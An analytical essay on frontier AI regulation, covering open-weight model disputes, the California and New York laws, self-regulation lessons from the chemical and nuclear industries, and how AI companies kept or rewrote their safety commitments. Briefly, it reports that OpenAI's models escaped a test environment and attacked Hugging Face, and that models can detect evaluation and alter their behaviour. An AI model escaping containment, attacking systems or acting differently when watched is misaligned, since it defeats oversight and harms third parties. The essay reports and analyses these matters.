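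Anthropic denies wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition without stopping criminals. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, and tighter controls on chip sales to China. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic's proposals would remove most of what makes open models useful. Compulsory testing is not a ban if most models pass, and Amodei praised proposals that would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. But whoever set the pass mark would have much power over Anthropic's competitors, which is the danger a16z describes.

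Some critics of Anthropic and OpenAI have no obvious reason to take a16z's side. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want the two companies to design the solution. Joe Lonsdale warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported. He is less independent because he helped fund Leading the Future, but he also owns a stake in Anthropic that would gain value if rules entrenched the company.

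Investors can capture policy too, by getting rules weakened or blocked. Signs of this include a16z's suggestion of a $50 billion exemption in New York and a former partner's job advising the White House. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after negotiations that industry heavily influenced. None of this proves that officials acted against their own judgment. The Trump administration may have hired people from venture capital because it already agreed with them.

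A proposal's wording is better evidence of whether it protects large companies than its backers' motives are. Requiring a licence or a pass mark on a test could protect incumbents even if every supporter was sincere. Requiring companies with at least $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework gives incumbents very little protection.

### Why are open models hard to regulate?

The dispute over SB 1047 showed that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor, repair, recall or switch off the copies, or stop people from removing their safeguards.

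Both sides accept these facts. a16z and Y Combinator were among the first to sign Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which acknowledges that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The letter had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells more chips when there are more models to run (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

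A law that requires developers to prevent misuse or guarantee a shutdown is much harder for open developers to follow than for closed ones. The AI Alliance, an industry group, called an earlier version of the RAISE Act unworkable for the open-source developers it covered. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An open developer can comply with SB 53 by honestly describing how it assesses a model before publishing the weights. But it will miss many incidents that a closed developer would notice, so the state will learn less about what open models do.

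The signatories argue that openness also makes AI safer, because defenders can study and adapt the models. An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Weber and Renbarger report that safeguards stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from helping Hugging Face respond, so its security team used GLM, an open Chinese model. This is only one case, and closed developers could solve the problem by giving trusted defenders special access. Anthropic expects open models to favour attackers in biology, since vaccines are slow to make.

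### Do American rules push builders towards Chinese models?

Critics of safety rules argue that they make American developers slower and less willing to publish their models' weights, so startups that want a cheap model they can adapt choose a Chinese one. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as a warning of what happens when policy neglects competitiveness. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) blames the Biden administration for favouring closed models while Chinese developers took over open ones.

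Chinese open models have done well. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at about a third of the price of its leading American rivals. *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by the venture firm Wing, gives it 57.1 on an index of model performance, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lead of American or closed models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Wing also found that American laboratories' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, had fallen from about 70% to 30% in a year. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most businesses do, so the shift in the whole market is likely to be smaller.

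The timing doesn't fit the claim that safety laws caused China's lead in open-source AI. Anjney Midha, an a16z partner, said in October 2025 that open-source AI was "China's game right now" (Nolan, 2025). SB 53 took effect more than two months later, and no American law had stopped companies from publishing weights. Uncertainty about future rules may have discouraged a few companies, but *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (Axios, 2026) gives a commercial reason: closed models can make more money.

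Companies are switching to Chinese models more because of price than because of regulation. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. Compliance costs of around 1% can't explain why a competing model sells for a third of the price. SB 53 also gives a startup no direct reason to switch, because the startup has no duties under the law whether it builds on Claude or Kimi.

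The argument would be much stronger against a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one in SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no territorial limit, but the state would struggle to enforce an order against a company in Beijing. If an American developer had to withhold its weights while a Chinese rival published an equally dangerous model, the public would be little safer and the American company would lose customers. The case for a ban therefore depends on how far ahead American models are, or on whether China would agree to similar limits.

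Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. China is stricter in that respect than California, which requires no approval before launch, yet Chinese developers have caught up anyway. But the Chinese rules are largely about political content and don't cover services offered only abroad, so they are weak evidence of what catastrophic-risk duties would cost. China also controls exports of some AI technology and could restrict future open releases, but it couldn't recall weights that American companies had already downloaded.

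American export controls have slowed China less than their supporters hoped. Anthropic argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and attributes China's progress partly to smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). After the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

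For most startups, losing access to those models would cost far more than SB 53 does. A company spending $300,000 a year on Kimi K3 would pay about $900,000 for the same amount of work from a leading American model. In July, more than 200 startups and investors, including leaders from Y Combinator, were forming a Little Tech Alliance. They began by writing to the administration to oppose any ban.

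## When does an industry regulate itself well?

If the law doesn't regulate the development of AI models, developers decide for themselves how careful to be. a16z says much more about what legislators shouldn't do than about why developers would take enough care without a law requiring it. Supporters of self-regulation do offer an explanation, and other industries have tried regulating themselves.

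### The case for companies writing their own rules

An AI developer has the training records, the test results and the logs of what users ask for. A regulator sees what the developer hands over, usually later, and seldom employs enough specialists to interpret it. Other dangerous industries have the same problem. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which found complacency in both the government and the oil industry. The commission wanted a stronger regulator but concluded that the industry also had to police itself. It doubted that officials could match the industry's expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

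Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, whereas a developer that discovers a new danger can rewrite its safety framework within weeks. The developer can then apply the change in every country where it operates, while governments would have to negotiate with each other to do the same.

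In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) count this ability to work across borders among the advantages of voluntary measures. They add that companies can try different methods and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. The last of these matters because lawyers edit documents that may become evidence in court, and engineers may learn to keep their worries out of writing.

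Self-regulated companies still answer to other people. Customers can leave after a scandal, and a bank or hospital can ask for proof of safety before it buys. Skilled researchers can move to a rival they consider more responsible. Insurers can charge careless companies more.

Companies can also put pressure on each other. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, describes how this might work without formal penalties. Executives can shame a lagging company in front of its peers, and a shared code can gradually change what managers consider normal. Companies also copy safety methods that save them money. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that an industry may be able to reduce harm more cheaply than a government could.

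For AI, developers have made most of this case. They publish safety frameworks, and several share safety research through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members in Wang and colleagues' study were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Officials have also relied on voluntary cooperation, both in the White House commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 and in President Trump's 2026 order on testing new models. Few of these developers and officials present self-regulation as a permanent substitute for law. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed Illinois's frontier law.

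a16z's case for use rules is different. Supporters of self-regulation agree that developers need safety rules and want the companies to write and police them. a16z wants the law to punish misuse, and its argument doesn't depend on developers policing each other. It also fears that the largest companies would use officially approved industry rules to keep rivals out. But the two arguments are connected. If lawsuits and prosecutions can't deter the largest disasters, and the law sets no rules on development, the public has to depend on the developers' own precautions.

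### Why companies that prefer safety may still cut it

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, will each earn $100 million from their next models if both keep a set of safeguards. A company that drops the safeguards saves $20 million and releases its model sooner, which wins it $30 million of business from a rival that has kept them. But dropping them makes an accident more likely, and an accident would bring lost customers and harsher laws for the whole industry. Suppose this added risk costs A and B $25 million each, on average, for every company that drops its safeguards.

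| Profit in millions of dollars | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 45, B earns 125 |
| A drops its safeguards | A earns 125, B earns 45 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

Whether or not B keeps its safeguards, A earns $25 million more by dropping its own. B faces the same choice, so both drop their safeguards and earn $70 million instead of $100 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger. Even if the companies promise each other to keep the safeguards, each still gains $25 million by breaking its promise.

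A penalty can change the choice if it is large enough and likely enough. Call the chance of detection *p*, the penalty *F* and the gain from breaking the rule *G*. A company that cares only about money will keep the rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Here *G* is $25 million. With a penalty of $100 million and a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of cheating is $10 million, so the company cheats. If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the expected cost is $30 million and the company complies. If the chance stays at 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter cheating. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine, since losing an insurance policy or a major customer can cost the company just as much.

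An industry body may find it hard to impose a penalty that large because its members can leave. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. AI developers that jointly penalised a competitor for releasing a model too early might look a lot like a cartel.

Companies that deal with each other for years may keep their safeguards without formal penalties. Suppose company A gains $25 million by dropping its safeguards this year. If company B responds by dropping its own in every later year, A then loses $30 million a year compared with continued cooperation. That threat can lead both companies to keep their safeguards, but only if each can see what the other is doing. The threat also fails if a company expects the winner of this year's race to dominate the market permanently, because later years then matter little.

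Competition creates the problem in this example. If a company couldn't win business by releasing early, dropping the safeguards would save it $20 million and cost it $25 million, so both companies would keep them without any agreement. Companies also hurry for other reasons. The Deepwater Horizon commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk at the well. They had a less risky alternative each time, and at least seven of the decisions saved time.

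### What an agreement between companies can leave out

Even perfect enforcement would only make companies follow the rules they had agreed on. Suppose another safeguard would cost each company $20 million and spare the public $200 million in expected harm, but wouldn't make either company any money. The companies would have no financial reason to add it to their rules.

King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen who overfish ruin their own catch, so they have a direct interest in limits. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation, and a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people believe about pollution without reducing the pollution itself.

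Companies may also adopt a code on paper and skip the expensive parts, which economists call moral hazard. Outsiders can read an AI developer's safety framework but can rarely tell how thoroughly the developer ran the tests. Even a developer that follows its own testing rules honestly could be wrong about what its model will do. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem.

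A code can also attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. Careless companies gain the most from belonging to a respected group, because customers and officials then find it harder to tell them from careful ones. After an accident, they can argue in court that they followed accepted practice. As more of them join, membership becomes a weaker sign that a company is safe, and the careful members have less reason to pay for high standards.

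### Did Responsible Care make chemical companies cleaner?

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

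The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements when King and Lenox wrote.

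King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that plants had to file with the federal government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, as adverse selection would predict.

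Members also did not improve faster than other firms. One analysis found that they improved more slowly, and another, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, found no statistically significant effect. The second analysis depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did, which would have made them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought Responsible Care was working. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped to clean up non-members by drawing attention to them.

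Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more carefully for firms choosing whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

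The published study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference is nearly four years of progress. The estimate would be wrong if companies applied lessons from one plant to another, for example if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana. The finding that membership brought no improvement is more reliable than the exact figure, because King and Lenox also reached it using a different method.

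The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, though both estimates are favourable. A likely explanation is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers and wreck its plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers should be better at preventing failures that hurt them directly, such as a leak of customers' data, than at preventing an attack on strangers.

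Responsible Care later became stricter, requiring independent certification of every member from 2005 (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). According to a federal report that Andrew King cites, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Research on voluntary pollution programmes in general is more divided, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

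### Why did nuclear operators accept inspection by their peers?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which supporters of self-regulation often cite as a success. By 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

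INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, and its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. According to a presentation published by CSIS, INPO can take a problem to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

The operators had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. INPO explains, in a document on the website of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the industry supported it because any one utility's actions affect all the others. Some of those effects are financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, all operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO's inspectors are far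 better than the NRC's, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. King and Lenox add that government regulation had reduced competition between utilities. An operator therefore had little business to win from careful rivals by cutting corners.

INPO could also rely on the NRC. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the NRC did not routinely use its evaluations in place of government inspections. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The two organisations still work together, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

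The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes operators more candid but leaves the public less informed. The Government Accountability Office found about 12 occasions in two years when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made nuclear power, because nearly every operator joined at about the same time, which left no comparable group of non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The scholar Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution.

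The Deepwater Horizon commission nonetheless recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. It wanted regular audits, sanctions for poor performers, and a requirement that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. It also insisted that the body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group. An AI industry body that both lobbied for developers and judged their safety would lack that separation.

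### When should a regulator step in?

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine trust with punishment. The regulator first assumes that a company is acting in good faith and tries to persuade it to comply. If the company keeps breaking the rules, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, then a prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, because they expected persuasion to settle most cases.

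They reason that some companies obey because they think it right and others only when it benefits them, and a regulator can't tell them apart at first. Punishing everyone wastes inspectors' time and makes willing companies resentful, while relying only on persuasion lets calculating companies take advantage. By starting gently, the regulator learns which kind of company it is dealing with. The severe penalties at the top make the early warnings credible. The steps in between matter too, because companies know that a regulator that can only send letters or close a company down will hardly ever close one.

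Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. SB 53 is close to this, except that nobody has to approve a developer's framework. Senator Gounardes's proposal for minimum standards in New York would partly fill that gap.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when such promises lead to action. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Regulators may have threatened the facilities they already distrusted, which could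 explain part of the difference. Still, the results support Ayres and Braithwaite's mixture of frequent inspection and restraint. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, which summarises another study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if the minority of free riders are forced to comply.

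Gradual escalation is harder to apply to catastrophes. An inspector can warn a factory that leaks a little every month many times before anyone dies, but a frontier developer's first serious failure might be the disaster. The regulator would have to respond to near misses and bad audit results, and be able to escalate quickly. SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of near miss, but it gives California no power to stop a release.

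### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

King names outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules as features of successful programmes. The contrast between the chemical and nuclear power industries suggests several more features.

| Condition | Responsible Care before outside certification | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident is costly for the others | Yes, mainly through reputation | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Partly, through reputation and the threat of new laws |
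| Nearly every company belongs | No | Yes | No |
| Companies gain little by rushing ahead of careful rivals | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can measure the results | Yes for pollution, through federal reporting | Largely | Poorly |
| Someone independent checks compliance | No | Yes, INPO and the NRC | Only in places; Illinois requires audits, but California and New York don't |
| Breaking the rules costs more than it gains | No | Probably | Doubtful |
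| A regulator can step in | Yes for breaches of pollution law, but not of the code | Yes | Partly |
| Companies can meet to revise the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last condition is clearly in place for frontier AI. It helps that the industry is small, with a few developers building most of the leading models. But none of the six Frontier Model Forum members in Wang and colleagues' study was Chinese, and Chinese open models now compete closely with theirs. Forum members scored higher than other companies on the White House commitments, but this may only mean that the more careful companies joined.

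The entry on regulators is the hardest to judge. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, a penalty the chemical association never threatened. The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could force a developer to withdraw its models. That is more drastic than anything in SB 53, but no law ties it to a developer's safety framework, so it gives companies little guidance about which promises they must keep.

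Legislators could supply some of the missing conditions. They could require audits everywhere, set penalties that exceed the gain from cheating, or make developers insure each other as Price-Anderson does for nuclear operators. Reducing the reward for being first would be much harder, because antitrust law exists to keep companies competing and American legislators can't slow a laboratory in Beijing. They also can't require a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is until researchers have invented one.

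## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so their record can now be checked. Voluntary commitments can fail in four ways: a company can break one, word it so loosely that nothing would count as a breach, rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, or never make one. Critics tend to call all of these broken promises, which is unfair to a company that kept a modest promise and too lenient on one that made none.

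### What did the companies promise?

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia and Adobe, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share safety information with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-made images and sound, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these commitments.

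The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were stricter. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Twenty companies signed, three of them Chinese. But each company chose its own thresholds, so the strictness of the promise depended on where it set them.

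The newest promise is the Paris Call of November 9, 2026, which came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The extra governments may have signed later, since the declaration was still open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*).

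Developers that signed the Paris Call committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed a very similar shutdown requirement.

### How did companies score on the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They turned 30 phrases from the eight commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff handle its model weights. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team counted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

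The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is slightly inflated because eight of the companies made no image or audio models but still got full marks for labelling such output. Without those points, the average is about 50%.

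Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This is a serious gap because developers can't control stolen weights any more than published ones. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but it can't exceed 21% when eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Some of the zeros mean little, since several signatories largely don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

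The other results suggest that companies kept the promises that also helped their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government.

The study scores only public evidence, which is its main limit. A zero means the researchers found no published proof, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights very well and say nothing, because a detailed description would help a thief. The study is therefore weak evidence about how many promises the companies kept, but much better evidence that outsiders couldn't check about half of what the companies had promised.

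The method could also favour companies, because published evidence of a practice earned the point even if the company's other conduct conflicted with that practice. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

### What do the newer scorecards measure?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the text of each framework, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks where a company wrote "may" instead of "will".

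The median score was 18%. The criteria describe practices that other industries developed over decades, so a young industry was bound to score badly. A fairer benchmark is the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. A company that copied all of these would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

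The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence, each choosing how to weight the indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

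The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. Some of its indicators also measure agreement with campaigners more than safety. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's survey, or for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. None of the companies had promised to do either.

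| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Text of safety framework, 2025 | Safety index, mid-2026 (highest possible 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 |

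OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the two studies used different criteria. OpenAI could earn a point from Wang and colleagues by publishing evidence that it had tested a model, but a high score from Stelling and colleagues required it to say in advance what result would make it stop. Companies did much better at showing that they had acted than at committing to specific future actions.

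### Promises that companies broke

A broken promise is easy to prove only if the promise was specific and outsiders can see whether the company kept it. A promise to publish a document meets both conditions, so the clearest breaches are cases where a company failed to publish a document it had promised.

Stelling and colleagues name six companies that signed the Seoul commitments and hadn't published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight among the 20 signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still hadn't published one when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, two years after the summit. Mistral may have written one privately, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies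 to give regulators a framework, but that wouldn't meet the promise it made at Seoul to publish one.

Five months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call, which praises the Seoul commitments for laying the groundwork. The governments and the other companies do not seem to have made keeping the Seoul commitments a condition of signing.

xAI provides a case of a missing safety report. Its framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI could reply that its framework was still a draft. That is a weak excuse, because the delay was its own. The draft dated from February, and xAI didn't publish a final version until August. By then it had removed the draft's specific danger thresholds, some of which Grok 4 had already exceeded in tests of its hacking ability.

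### Promises too vague to break

Most of the frameworks leave the important decisions open. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically say they "may consider" pausing development, or will do so "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

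Companies can reasonably leave their choice of safeguards open, because nobody knows yet which ones will work on future models. That uncertainty is a much weaker reason for not saying how much danger is too much, since a company can decide that without knowing how the next model will work.

Several companies also measure a model's danger against what rivals have already released. Suppose each company allows itself to add one unit of risk to the level of the most dangerous model on the market. After ten releases, the accepted risk can rise by ten units without any company breaking its rule. The Frontier Model Forum answers that a fixed limit could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore it. Both points are right, so a single company can't solve the problem by rewording its framework.

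The Paris Call has the same weakness. Developers agreed to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could therefore change nothing and say it had complied. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported. It is also weaker in one respect than the Seoul commitments, because companies promised to be able to switch a model off, whereas at Seoul they had promised not to develop one they couldn't make safe enough.

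### Promises that companies rewrote

A company that controls its own framework can remove a rule before doing something that would have broken it. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's, and found that both frameworks had become less specific. Neither company published a clear justification for the changes. The table also includes Anthropic, which did explain its reasons.

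| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside tests of safeguards | Commits to them | No commitment |
| xAI: telling the police about threats | Will notify them "immediately" | "May notify" them |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Gives an example: doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Accelerating progress "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Names three internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
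| Google DeepMind: comparison with rivals | None | May use the risk added relative to competitors to justify a release |
| Anthropic: pausing alone | Commits to it | Will consider it, depending on what competitors do |

Google DeepMind may have kept its three councils and only stopped naming them, so the vaguer document doesn't prove that the company has become less careful. But outsiders can no longer use the document to hold the company to getting the councils' approval for a model.

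Anthropic made the most disputed change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, even if no other company did the same. In version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause alone. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length and say the other two companies did not explain theirs.

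Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This can be true. Suppose five equally advanced developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, or about 5% in all. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4%. But the other four might become more dangerous without it, for example because they lose the benefit of its safety research. If the risk from each rises above 1.25%, the pause has made the world less safe.

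Nobody can measure that effect, so a company has to guess at it, and it makes more money if it decides to continue. The argument is also weaker for a company in the lead, because its rivals' models can't yet do what its newest model can. Anthropic has often been in that position. Its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute calls the model's ability to do this without human help unprecedented.

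Anthropic's old promise was weaker than some critics imply. The previous version of its policy already included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. The revision made that exception the general rule.

One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which are still in place. It is unclear whether the revisions break those commitments, because the companies set their own thresholds and can change them.

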